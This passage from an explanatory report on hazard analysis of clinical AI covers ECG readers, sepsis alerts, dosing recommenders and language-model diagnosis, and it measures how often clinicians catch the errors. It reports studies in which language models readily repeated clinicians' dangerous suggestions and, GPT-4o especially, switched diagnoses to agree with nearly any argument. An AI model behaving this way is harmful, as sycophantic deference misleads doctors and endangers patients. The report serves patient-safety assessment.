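Lindow and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Tsai and others that addresses this. Doctors training in internal medicine read two equally difficult sets of ECGs, one with the computer's interpretation and one without. For ECGs the computer read correctly, seeing its interpretation raised the doctors' share of correct readings from 53% to 68%. For those it misread, seeing its interpretation lowered the share from 57% to 48%. The doctors therefore misread 43% of the ECGs the computer got wrong even when they hadn't seen its interpretation, and seeing it added only nine percentage points.

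If correct software readings raise accuracy by 15 points and wrong ones lower it by nine, the software would improve accuracy overall unless it was wrong more than about 62% of the time. But that calculation gives every ECG equal weight, and a correct reading of a harmless rhythm does not compensate for an unneeded anticoagulant.

Lindow and colleagues describe another experiment, which used simulated cases, that suggests the computer influences doctors more strongly. The computer gave the wrong rhythm for two ECGs, and only 24% of primary care doctors corrected one and 10% corrected the other. Correction rates were 53% in Swedish primary care and 76% at Bogun's hospital, so a safety team can't assume that a published rate applies to its own clinic.

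Grauer advises doctors to read the ECG before looking at the printout, except those who, like him, have read many thousands of ECGs and save a great deal of time by using the printout. He blames the doctor, not the computer, when a wrong diagnosis gets through. His advice is sensible for an individual doctor, but it would be a mistake to assume in a hazard log that doctors will follow it, since nearly half the wrong diagnoses in the Swedish study got through.

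### Newer software, and what doctors change

Bogun and colleagues' figures are more than 20 years old and describe rule-based software, in which programmers write the criteria for a diagnosis. According to *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study from 2025, programs now range from rule-based software to deep learning, but they still make errors and need a clinician's oversight. The old error rate doesn't apply to AI tools, and the correction rate may not either, because an AI tool may fail on different ECGs and doctors may trust it more.

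Conventional automatic ECG readers are also still in use. Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025), in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, compared a machine's readings with those of cardiologists in 526 patients and found about 39% wrong in some respect. That figure covers every kind of abnormality, so it isn't comparable with Bogun's 19%. In one case, the machine labelled a 78-year-old man's slow conduction between the heart's chambers as atrial fibrillation, and in another it missed a 70-year-old woman's atrial fibrillation.

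*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, also from 2025, found that doctors changed about 30% of 159,630 automated readings. The share was 24.7% among doctors with less than 15 years' experience and 41.5% among those with 16 to 23 years, but only 28.4% among those with more than 36. The researchers describe this as a rising trend, though the last group hardly fits it. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean that the automated readings were often wrong, because doctors may change correct ones. A wrong reading that everyone accepts also looks the same in these data as a correct one.

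The evidence on AI readers is mostly about accuracy. In 2019, Smith, whom the ECG blog is named after, and colleagues reported that a deep neural network diagnosed atrial fibrillation more accurately than a conventional program, even after doctors had checked the program's readings. In *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026), six cardiologists looked for heart muscle disease, first on the ECG alone and then with an AI tool's diagnosis and probability score. Their average sensitivity and specificity both rose, although some of the gain may come from reading the ECG a second time, as in the reader study of the prostate tool.

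Doctors also want to know how such tools perform in everyday practice. In *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, an interview study from August 2026, the researchers warn that a false positive could lead to unneeded tests, monitoring or admission, and that a false negative could delay treatment. They recommend that evaluations of AI tools measure effects such as referrals and additional investigations. Bogun and colleagues counted much the same effects in 2004.

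### When the doctor cannot see the error

A doctor who doubts a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation can look for P waves on the ECG. Some AI tools are meant to find conditions that leave no such visible sign. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, a review from July 2026, gives early weakness of the heart's main pumping chamber and future atrial fibrillation as examples of what doctors often cannot detect on an ECG. Rereading the ECG is therefore a poor risk control for these tools. To check a warning of a weak heart, the doctor needs another test, usually an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart).

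In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 people have a weak heart, and an AI tool flags 85 of them along with 990 healthy people. If everyone flagged has an echocardiogram, the doctors correct every false alarm, but 990 of the scans would have counted as unneeded tests in Bogun's study. The doctors might instead skip the scan for half of those flagged because the ECGs look normal to them. If how an ECG looks to them is unrelated to who is ill, they would avoid about 495 unneeded scans but miss 42 or 43 of the 85 people the tool correctly flagged.

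## A sepsis alert and the doctor who acts on it

A specialist can correct a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation weeks after the software makes it. Doctors have far less time with sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs as it responds to an infection. The patient may die before treatment works if warning software raises the alarm too late, and a false alarm may lead the doctor to give drugs that can only do harm.

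### Late-onset sepsis

Premature babies are especially vulnerable to sepsis. In late-onset sepsis, which begins after the first week of life, the bacteria come from the baby's surroundings rather than from the mother. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) attributes 13% of newborn deaths worldwide to sepsis of all kinds. Even in high-income countries, 39% of cases end in death or significant disability.

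The early signs of sepsis in newborns resemble those of other conditions, and a blood culture, the laboratory test for bacteria in the blood, often confirms sepsis only after it has advanced. Doctors therefore tend to prescribe antibiotics as soon as they suspect it. This saves some babies, but it exposes others to side effects for no benefit and encourages resistant bacteria.

A Dutch hospital was developing a model to warn doctors of sepsis before they suspected it. The model ran in the background for research, and doctors did not yet use its results. Rismani and colleagues used the model to try out a hazard analysis method from other industries.

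### From losses to causes

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts treat safety as a control problem. They ask who or what can act on the patient, directly or through others, and when each action would be dangerous. The engineer Nancy Leveson and a colleague developed the method because accidents can happen even when every part works as designed.

Analysts start with the losses, meaning anything that the people involved value and could lose. They then list system-level hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the clinical use of the sepsis alert, Rismani and colleagues named five losses and three hazards, and marked which hazard could lead to which loss:

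| Hazard | Life or injury | Time | Reputation | Privacy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor misunderstands the model's output | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Doctor wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Doctor diagnoses sepsis too late | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

All three hazards are errors by the doctor. A missing alert comes later in STPA, as one of the causes, although most analyses of diagnostic software would record it as the hazard.

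The table can list several consequences for each hazard, unlike a hazard log with a single severity box. However, all three hazards can lead to loss of life or injury, so the worst-credible rule would give them all the same severity, as it tends to do with the hazards of a cancer tool.

The rows for needless antibiotics and late diagnosis are identical, although one baby receives a drug he doesn't need and the other goes without a drug that could save him. A "yes" under "life or injury" can mean a brief side effect or a death, and the loss can be likely or far-fetched, so the table doesn't show which loss is more credible. A team would need to estimate the probability of each loss after each hazard, as in an event tree.

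Some of the entries are also debatable. For example, the table lists no loss of time for wrongly prescribed antibiotics, but Rismani and colleagues later list wasted resources as one result of unnecessary treatment, and they count wasted resources as a loss of time.

### When doctors must use the alert

Next, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get. Rismani and colleagues drew two for the sepsis alert. In the first, doctors are free to ignore the alert, so the doctor is at the top, orders tests and treats the baby, and receives the alert as feedback. In the second, the hospital requires doctors to use the alert, which sits above the doctor as a control action because it limits what the doctor may do.

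Analysts then look for unsafe control actions. For each action in the diagram, they ask whether it could be dangerous to leave it out, to take it at all, to take it too early or too late, or to continue it for too long or too short a time. The study describes twelve:

| Control action | How it can be unsafe |
|---|---|
| Doctor orders a blood culture | Not ordered when needed, ordered without need, too late, too early |
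| Doctor diagnoses sepsis and prescribes | Not done when the baby has sepsis, done prematurely, done because of a misunderstanding, too late |
| Software alerts the doctor | No alert when the risk is high, false alarm, too late, too often |

Strictly speaking, the last row belongs only to the diagram in which doctors must use the alert. If the alert is optional, it is feedback, and analysts consider its failures only when they look for causes. A team that stopped before looking for causes would leave out the software's own errors.

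The distinction also matters for estimating harm. If doctors have to act on every alert, a false alarm is more likely to end in needless antibiotics than if they can use their own judgement. The hospital's written rule may not be enough to tell which diagram is right, because doctors may also feel obliged to follow an optional alert, as two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment did.

### How false alarms can cause misses

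The last step is to find loss scenarios, the circumstances in which someone would take an unsafe action. A doctor may assume that a baby is at low risk because no alert has appeared, or may order the wrong test because the alert comes without an explanation. A test of the model's accuracy would not reveal either problem.

One scenario connects the two opposing harms. If the software raises too many false alarms, doctors may start to ignore it or switch it off, and then miss a correct alert. An event tree that follows each alert to one patient leaves this out, because a false alarm for one baby increases the danger to another.

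In an invented example, a hospital can choose between two settings for an alert that monitors 100 babies with sepsis and many more without it:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 90 | 80 |
| False alarms | 900 | 200 |
| Share of correct alerts that doctors act on | 60% | 85% |
| Babies with sepsis whose doctors act on an alert | 54 | 68 |

With the higher threshold, the tool misses ten more babies but helps 14 more, because doctors still take its alerts seriously. An analyst who rated false alarms and misses without considering how one affects the other would conclude that raising the threshold made missed sepsis more likely.

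STPA can reveal such a connection, but it depends heavily on what the analysts put in the diagram. The first author carried out the sepsis analysis, relying mainly on a published article and conversations with two experts. She left out nurses and parents to keep the diagram simple, although a nurse may well be the first to see an alert. Rismani and colleagues also acknowledge that a diagram of control and feedback poorly represents people who reach a decision together.

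### What a guideword method adds

STPA takes more work than going through a list of guidewords, so it helps to know what the extra work gains. Stefanakos and colleagues applied both STPA and SHARD, the guideword method used to find the prostate tool's eight hazards, to the design of a two-armed robot. The robot holds up patients who cannot keep the position needed for a mammogram, which staff can't do because of the radiation.

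The team worked with radiographers, engineers and patient representatives to draw the procedure as a flow chart with eight main stages. They applied SHARD's guidewords to each step, and used STPA to look for unsafe actions by the radiographer or the patient. They recorded which method had led to each change in the robot's requirements:

| Requirements | SHARD only | STPA only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
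| Existing ones made stricter | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| New ones | 3 | 3 | 2 |

SHARD mostly led to locks and checks, such as preventing the arms from moving until the system has confirmed the patient's posture. STPA led to changes in communication. The system must show when an automatic judgement is provisional and whether the robot or the radiographer decides when to go on. The combined methods produced the rule that X-ray exposure stays locked until the patient and the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms.

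Stefanakos and colleagues think that either method alone would probably have missed some hazards. This is plausible, but the counts can't prove it, because the team had already covered technical faults with SHARD and deliberately limited STPA to human behaviour. The sepsis analysis shows that STPA can also cover the software's failures.

The STPA list of user errors includes trusting the automation too much, which could happen at any stage. The prostate tool's hazard table had no such entry. A team that has already used guidewords could therefore gain a lot from a short STPA of what users do.

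Neither method helped much with choosing among consequences. The team gave each entry one hazard level. "High" meant a direct or credible path to patient harm, unsafe motion, unintended exposure or operation outside safety limits. The lowest level, "annoyance", covered everything non-physical, although Stefanakos and colleagues accept that a patient could be deeply distressed.

### Testing treatment advice against unsafe doses

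In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) counted how often unsafe actions occurred with the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for adults with sepsis in intensive care. The system learned from past treatment decisions and whether the patients survived for 90 days. Its training data came from 17,083 patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a later experiment with the same system. The software divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns each block to one of 750 states of illness, and suggests doses for that state.

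Clinical experts helped define four unsafe decisions, two of which give too little treatment and two too much. The researchers then searched hospital records for moments when each was possible, and counted how often clinicians had made it:

| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 53.8% |
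| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 37.4% |

The AI Clinician recommended significantly fewer unsafe decisions than clinicians had made in three of the four situations. In the fourth, which involved patients with low blood pressure and too little fluid, the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers then retrained the model with a penalty for every unsafe decision. Across all 984,269 data points, clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe decisions (2.2%). The original model recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929 (1.9%), which was 12% fewer than the clinicians had made.

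This is a modest improvement for a model the researchers had explicitly penalised for these decisions. The total also counts all unsafe decisions as equally serious. Roughly 70% of the clinicians' unsafe decisions were of the first kind in the table, so the total mostly measures untreated low blood pressure and barely reflects overdoses.

It is also unclear how many of these decisions were dangerous. If clinicians leave low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, either they routinely endanger their patients or the definition of an unsafe decision includes many harmless ones. Festor and colleagues found that the untreated patients tended to be less ill, so their doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low pressure. Some were probably dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment. The researchers did not compare patients' outcomes after safe and unsafe decisions. Their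 scenarios are therefore good evidence of which consequences experts find credible, but not of how often those consequences occur.

### Whether doctors stop unsafe advice

The same group later tested doctors in a mock intensive care room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 doctors to choose fluid and vasopressor doses for six simulated patients with sepsis. After each choice, the doctor saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, and could change the doses. The researchers had made the recommendation unsafe for two patients. The companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, reports that doctors in a pilot test agreed with 93% of the safe or unsafe ratings.

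The doctors also had to say whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract compares 92% for unsafe advice with 29% for safe advice, but the 92% includes doctors who let the recommendation through and asked for a senior opinion. The 29% does not include such requests, so the comparison makes doctors look better at telling safe advice from unsafe than they were.

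Of the 76 unsafe recommendations, doctors therefore let about 13 through, about six without asking for help. At the retrained model's error rate, about 192 of 10,000 recommendations would be unsafe. If doctors let these through at the same rates, between 15 and 33 would reach the patient.

That estimate is probably too low, for the same reason that multiplying average miss rates understates how many tumours both the tool and the pathologist miss. In the hospital records, clinicians had made many of the decisions that the researchers defined as unsafe. A doctor who would have left the low blood pressure untreated anyway has no reason to overrule software that recommends the same. The unsafe doses in the simulation were extreme, and Festor and colleagues note that this may have made them easier to reject. The doctors also had no time pressure and no other patients.

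A doctor who stops a recommendation may also still be influenced by it. Doctors changed their own prescription in 46% of all trials after seeing the recommendation, and how far they moved towards the suggested dose did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A doctor may therefore stop the machine from giving a dangerous dose but still prescribe a more dangerous dose than they had first chosen.

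Eye tracking, which worked for half the doctors, showed that they looked at the AI screen more often after unsafe advice. They did not look more often at the explanations on it, or return to the patient's chart and monitor. They seem to have noticed something was wrong without using the explanations to find out why, like the radiologists who rarely opened the chart of features.

The experiment also included the nurse, whom the STPA diagram had left out. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, dropped their objection and accepted the unsafe advice. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 17%, but pressure from a nurse is clearly a credible path to harm. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), so a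 hospital that lets junior doctors use such a tool should make sure a senior colleague is available.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, in which the advice was often poor but less obviously dangerous. The 228 participants, all American critical care physicians, made six complex treatment decisions with help from an AI system. In the records of 6,928 patients, the system's recommendations had been better than doctors' decisions overall, but they were significantly worse in complex cases. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. They would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice, so they corrected much of it. But this doesn't show whether they would have done better without any advice,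 which an analyst needs to know to estimate the harm.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals already use sepsis alerts for adults, with mixed results. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, reports that the widely used Epic Sepsis Model detected 33% of patients with sepsis in an independent test. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

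At those rates, a hospital with 100 sepsis patients would get correct alerts for 33 of them and false alarms for about 242 other patients. The other 67 sepsis patients would get no alert, and the accuracy figures don't show how many of these cases doctors would recognise anyway.

The review is more positive about another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System. In a study at several hospitals with more than 590,000 patient encounters, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. If the quick response caused the whole difference, it would prevent about one death for every 30 patients. However, the study did not assign doctors to respond quickly or slowly, so they may have acted sooner when the diagnosis was obvious, or left alerts unanswered for patients who were already dying.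 The comparison also excludes patients whose sepsis the software missed.

Good accuracy on old records doesn't guarantee that an alert will help. Festor and colleagues mention a randomised trial of alerts for sudden kidney damage that found possible harm in some settings. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a May 2026 review, reports that most of the evidence on AI for sepsis is still retrospective. According to the review, AI is acceptable as support for a doctor's decision, but stronger evidence is needed before anyone uses it unsupervised.

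None of these figures measures alert fatigue. Doctors may plausibly stop paying attention when there are about seven false alarms for every correct alert, but their response can't be inferred from the alerts' accuracy. To find out, a hospital could record how quickly doctors act on correct alerts and check whether they are slower on wards with more false alarms. It would also have to review patients who developed sepsis without an alert, since a log of alerts doesn't include them.

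## A wrong diagnosis from a language model

A sepsis alert warns of one disease, and the doctor knows roughly what to do about it. Doctors can ask a language model about any patient, and a single answer may contain a diagnosis, further tests, a drug and advice on whether the patient can go home. If the diagnosis is wrong, the rest of the answer is probably wrong too.

### One answer, several recommendations

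Image software usually picks from a short list of outputs, so analysts can work out what follows from each possible error. They cannot list every error a language model might make, because it writes free text. The model's answer also depends on the question. A doctor who asks whether a patient's chest pain could be acid reflux may get a different answer from one who describes the same pain and asks for the most likely causes.

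Suppose a model mistakes a heart attack for reflux. It may then leave out the blood test for heart damage, recommend an antacid and advise sending the patient home. A safety team might log these as three separate hazards, each with a probability of 2%, and multiply the probabilities to get a chance of eight in a million that all three happen to the same patient. Multiplying is wrong here, as it was in the event tree for small tumours, because the errors share a cause. All three follow from one wrong diagnosis, so the true figure could be close to 2%.

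Free text is also harder to check than a mark on an image. A radiologist can look at the marked spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, as Sánchez points out. He suggests this may be why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, although nobody has tested the idea directly.

### Hospital stays replayed step by step

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, examined the decisions that AI systems make on the way to a diagnosis. They replayed 300 cases in steps, usually a day at a time for the hospital patients. At each step, the system received the results available by then and its own earlier decisions, but not the doctors' assessments or plans. It had to list possible diagnoses and recommend tests, treatment and where the patient should go next.

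The cases came from a cardiology department in China (96), a database of American hospital records called MIMIC-IV (96) and a set of teaching cases called ASCENT (108). The researchers tested seven systems on the Chinese cases. These included GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the smaller general model Gemma-3-27B, and two medical models, MedGemma-27B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B. The other two were set-ups in which a model plays several specialists and a critic. The researchers tested only four of the seven systems on the other cases, and they could run all four on their own computers. They did this for the American records because the data rules forbid sending patients' text to public AI services.

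Each decision received two scores:

| Score | Clinical validity | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unacceptable | None |
| 1 | Suboptimal but defensible | Mild and easily reversed |
| 2 | Acceptable | Moderate, such as a delayed diagnosis that matters |
| 3 | (not used) | Severe, such as death or permanent disability |

A decision gets the validity score of its least acceptable part and the harm score of its most dangerous part, including any important omission. Chen and colleagues call a decision "potentially unsafe" if its harm score is 2 or 3. They score validity and harm separately because an unjustified test may do no harm, while a defensible treatment can still be risky.

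The harm score applies the worst-credible rule to a single decision. The scoring instructions require a believable path to harm for the particular patient, so a theoretical worst case doesn't count. There is no score for likelihood, so a high harm score does not necessarily mean a high risk in ISO's sense.

### Right at discharge, unsafe on the way

The table covers only the replays in which the system reached an acceptable final diagnosis. It gives the share of those replays that had at least one potentially unsafe or unacceptable decision along the way.

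| Source of cases | Potentially unsafe | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| American hospital records | 76.2% | 51.0% |
| Teaching cases | 39.6% | 24.3% |

These figures are uncertain (the 95% confidence interval for the 55.2% runs from 42.9% to 66.9%), and the rows are not directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked only on the Chinese cases. Excluding them and the multi-specialist set-ups gives a figure of 63.6% for those cases. Longer stays also give a system more chances to go wrong, and the American stays averaged nearly six decision points, compared with fewer than three for the teaching cases.

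GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of its replays of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those acceptable replays included a potentially unsafe decision. About 32 of every 100 replays therefore combined an acceptable diagnosis with a potentially unsafe decision. Accuracy is also a poor way to rank the systems by safety. Gemma reached acceptable diagnoses more often than DeepSeek, but a larger share of its acceptable diagnoses followed a potentially unsafe decision.

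The most common fault in the Chinese cases was omitting an urgent action. Physicians gave this label to 42% of the faulty elements and labelled 15% as settling on a diagnosis too early. A hazard log with a single entry for "wrong diagnosis" would not cover an answer that names the right disease but leaves out an urgent drug.

The way Chen and colleagues replayed the cases helps explain how a system could make such omissions and still reach the right diagnosis. Each record continued as it had in reality, whatever the system recommended, so if the system failed to order a test that the real doctors had ordered, it still received the result at a later step. The doctors' work could make up for the system's omissions before the final diagnosis. If doctors had followed the system's advice instead, some of those final diagnoses might also have been wrong.

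The replay could also put a system at a disadvantage, because a useful test returned no result if the real doctors had never ordered it. The main results don't include a comparable rate for doctors, so it is unclear how many of the real treatment decisions for the same patients would have counted as potentially unsafe.

### Who decides what is harmful

Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored every decision, but Chen and colleagues based the rates above on human scores. They sampled 300 replays containing 1,372 decisions, and three people with clinical backgrounds scored each decision separately. The researchers used the middle score unless the three disagreed widely or one of them disputed a critical action, in which case a senior physician decided. They then weighted the results to represent all the replays.

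This was a sensible precaution, because the model judged 50% of all decisions to be potentially unsafe and the clinicians only 23.5%. On a scale called Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two reached only 0.21. Together, these figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 decisions:

| | Clinicians: unsafe | Clinicians: not unsafe |
|---|---|---|
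| Model: unsafe | 170 | 330 |
| Model: not unsafe | 65 | 435 |

The clinicians therefore confirmed only about a third of the model's warnings, and the model did not flag more than a quarter of the decisions that worried the clinicians. Lowering all the model's scores would reduce the false warnings but not the misses.

The clinicians did not agree with each other much better. When all ten annotators scored the same 50 errors in a pilot, their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was 0.16 on a similar scale. A hospital's severity rating for a language model's advice may therefore depend as much on who attends the workshop as on the advice. Everyone who scored the decisions knew the final diagnosis. They were told to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time, but an omitted test still looks worse to someone who knows what the disease was.

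All these scores describe foreseeable harm, meaning what could happen if someone followed the advice. No patient received treatment based on the advice, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates of patient harm. Foreseeable harm is reasonable to measure before a hospital deploys a system, but it includes dangerous advice that a doctor would have stopped, so an analyst also needs to know how often doctors would stop it.

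Chen and colleagues cite one figure from real use, in African primary care. There, 67 (58%) of the 115 actively harmful recommendations made by a language model reached the final clinical documentation. The clinician therefore looks like a weak risk control, but a recommendation in the notes has not necessarily harmed the patient, and the clinician may sometimes have had the same idea independently.

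### When the doctor's guess reaches the model

In most of the earlier cases, the software makes an error and the clinician may or may not catch it. With a language model, the error can also start with the doctor. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this with 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used eight models, some set to do different amounts of reasoning before answering, for a total of 21 variants.

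Each variant first worked on the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and was told to do its own analysis. The "expert" list contained the correct diagnosis. The "adversarial" list left it out and included steps that an inexperienced doctor might take, some of them dangerous.

With the expert list, the share of simulations in which the model included the correct diagnosis rose by 20.4 percentage points on average. With the adversarial list, it fell by 5.4 points. The rise is less impressive than it looks because the model could copy the correct diagnosis from the list. The fall varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, GPT-5 without extra reasoning lost 10.4, and Gemini 3 Pro at its higher reasoning setting lost none.

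The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Physicians had rated the harmful steps by severity, and the table shows the share of these steps that each model repeated at least once in 20 simulations of the case.

| Possible harm | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 89.8% | 59.3% | 39.0% |
| Moderate | 87.9% | 48.5% | 34.3% |
| Severe | 90.2% | 37.7% | 31.1% |
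| Death | 77.8% | 25.9% | 11.1% |

A doctor who asks once would see these steps less often than the table suggests. When Lopez and colleagues counted only steps that appeared in more than half of the simulations, the average for potentially fatal steps across all variants fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. A hospital could use the same filter by running each question several times and keeping only the recommendations that appear in more than half of the runs. However, the filter kept only about 73% of the helpful steps from the expert lists.

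Telling the model that the doctor was unsure also helped. All three models that the researchers tested this way recovered the diagnoses they had lost to the adversarial list and still benefited from the expert list. However, neither this prompt nor the others the researchers tried reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal steps.

These results undermine the usual argument for a second opinion, which is that two people rarely make the same mistake independently. GPT-5 without extra reasoning included the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of simulations when it worked alone and in 65.1% after the adversarial list. At these rates, if doctors overlooked the correct diagnosis in 100 patients, the model would also miss it in about 25 of them when given only a description of the patient, and in about 35 when also given the doctor's wrong guesses. Both figures are probably too low, since the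 cases that doctors get wrong tend to be hard for models as well.

### What the model's agreement is worth

Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician argue with the models. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis when a model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model had chosen the right one. The last column below shows how likely a doctor is to be right when the model changes its answer, assuming doctors are right in half of their disagreements with the model.

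| Model | Switched when the doctor was right | Switched when the doctor was wrong | Doctor right, given a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 51% |
| GPT-5 without extra reasoning | 86% | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5 with extra reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 80% |

GPT-4o agrees with nearly any argument a doctor makes, so its agreement is almost no evidence that the doctor is right. GPT-5 with extra reasoning switches far less often, which makes its agreement better evidence. But it also kept its wrong diagnosis in nearly three-quarters of the cases in which the doctor was right. Doctors can overrule it, but when it doesn't change its diagnosis, some may conclude that they are wrong.

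For models that agree too readily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's opinion before telling it the doctor's. This keeps a doctor's mistaken diagnosis from influencing the model, but the doctor may then defer to a mistaken answer. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. It is probably best for the doctor to write down a diagnosis before consulting the model, leave it out of the question and compare the two answers afterwards. This takes more time, and it works only if the notes the doctor pastes into the model don't already contain the diagnosis.

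### A correction can cause a new error

Even a correct objection doesn't always make a model's later advice safe. Chen and colleagues stopped a replay at the system's first significant error and gave it different kinds of feedback. When the system was told only to reconsider, it fixed the error at the next step in 24.8% of cases. When the feedback explained what was wrong, what to do instead and why, it fixed the error in 73.6%. The results for 100 such detailed corrections were roughly:

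| Result of a detailed correction | Cases |
|---|---|
| Error fixed, and the next two steps were safe | 40 |
| Error fixed, but a new potentially unsafe problem followed | 21 |
| Error fixed, but the next decision was still not defensible | 13 |
| Error not fixed | 26 |

New potentially unsafe problems unrelated to the original error appeared after 30.2% of detailed corrections and 19.7% of bare rejections. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept relying on corrections that new results had made out of date. The confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about 2 to 19 percentage points, and a model rather than a doctor wrote the corrections. Still, a safety team that lists "doctor corrects the model" as a risk control should also check the model's later recommendations.

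### Doctors who received wrong advice on purpose

These two studies tested only models. In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan tested doctors in a randomised trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the original recommendations, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

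| | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the reasoning score was 14.0 percentage points lower with the flawed advice (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), and first-choice accuracy was 18.3 points lower.

Both averages include the three cases in which the advice was sound. The 22 doctors in the flawed-advice group made 132 diagnoses, so the unadjusted gap of 14.4 points amounts to about 19 extra wrong ones. If all 19 were among the 66 diagnoses made with flawed advice, the errors in the advice turned nearly three in ten of those diagnoses from right to wrong. According to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service, only about 70% of participants consulted the advice, so the effect on those who read it may have been larger.

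As in the study of wrong mammogram categories, nobody worked without advice, so some of the gap may exist because the original recommendations helped the other group. Sánchez adds that every participant had taken the course. The trial therefore shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors after the training, but it does not show whether the training helped.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases, and this time all of them received advice that contained errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light showing how reliable its advice was likely to be. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than those of the other half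 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The researchers based the traffic light on ratings by three language models from different families. Other models may easily spot an error that a person has inserted into an otherwise sound answer but be much worse at spotting one that ChatGPT makes by itself, because they could make the same error. The light would then be green when the doctor most needs a warning. The trial doesn't show how well the remedy works against such errors.

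Inserted errors also limit what we can learn from the change of model. The researchers chose the mistakes in both trials, so a more accurate model would not have made fewer of them. A newer model can still change how convincing the text around the error is and how much the doctors trust the model's name.

Evidence from more realistic settings is mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports signs of overreliance when doctors received suggestions while still gathering information in a simulated consultation. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence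 against wholesale copying, but a comparison of all the notes could easily miss a few cases in which a doctor accepted a serious error.

### Whether better models are trusted too much

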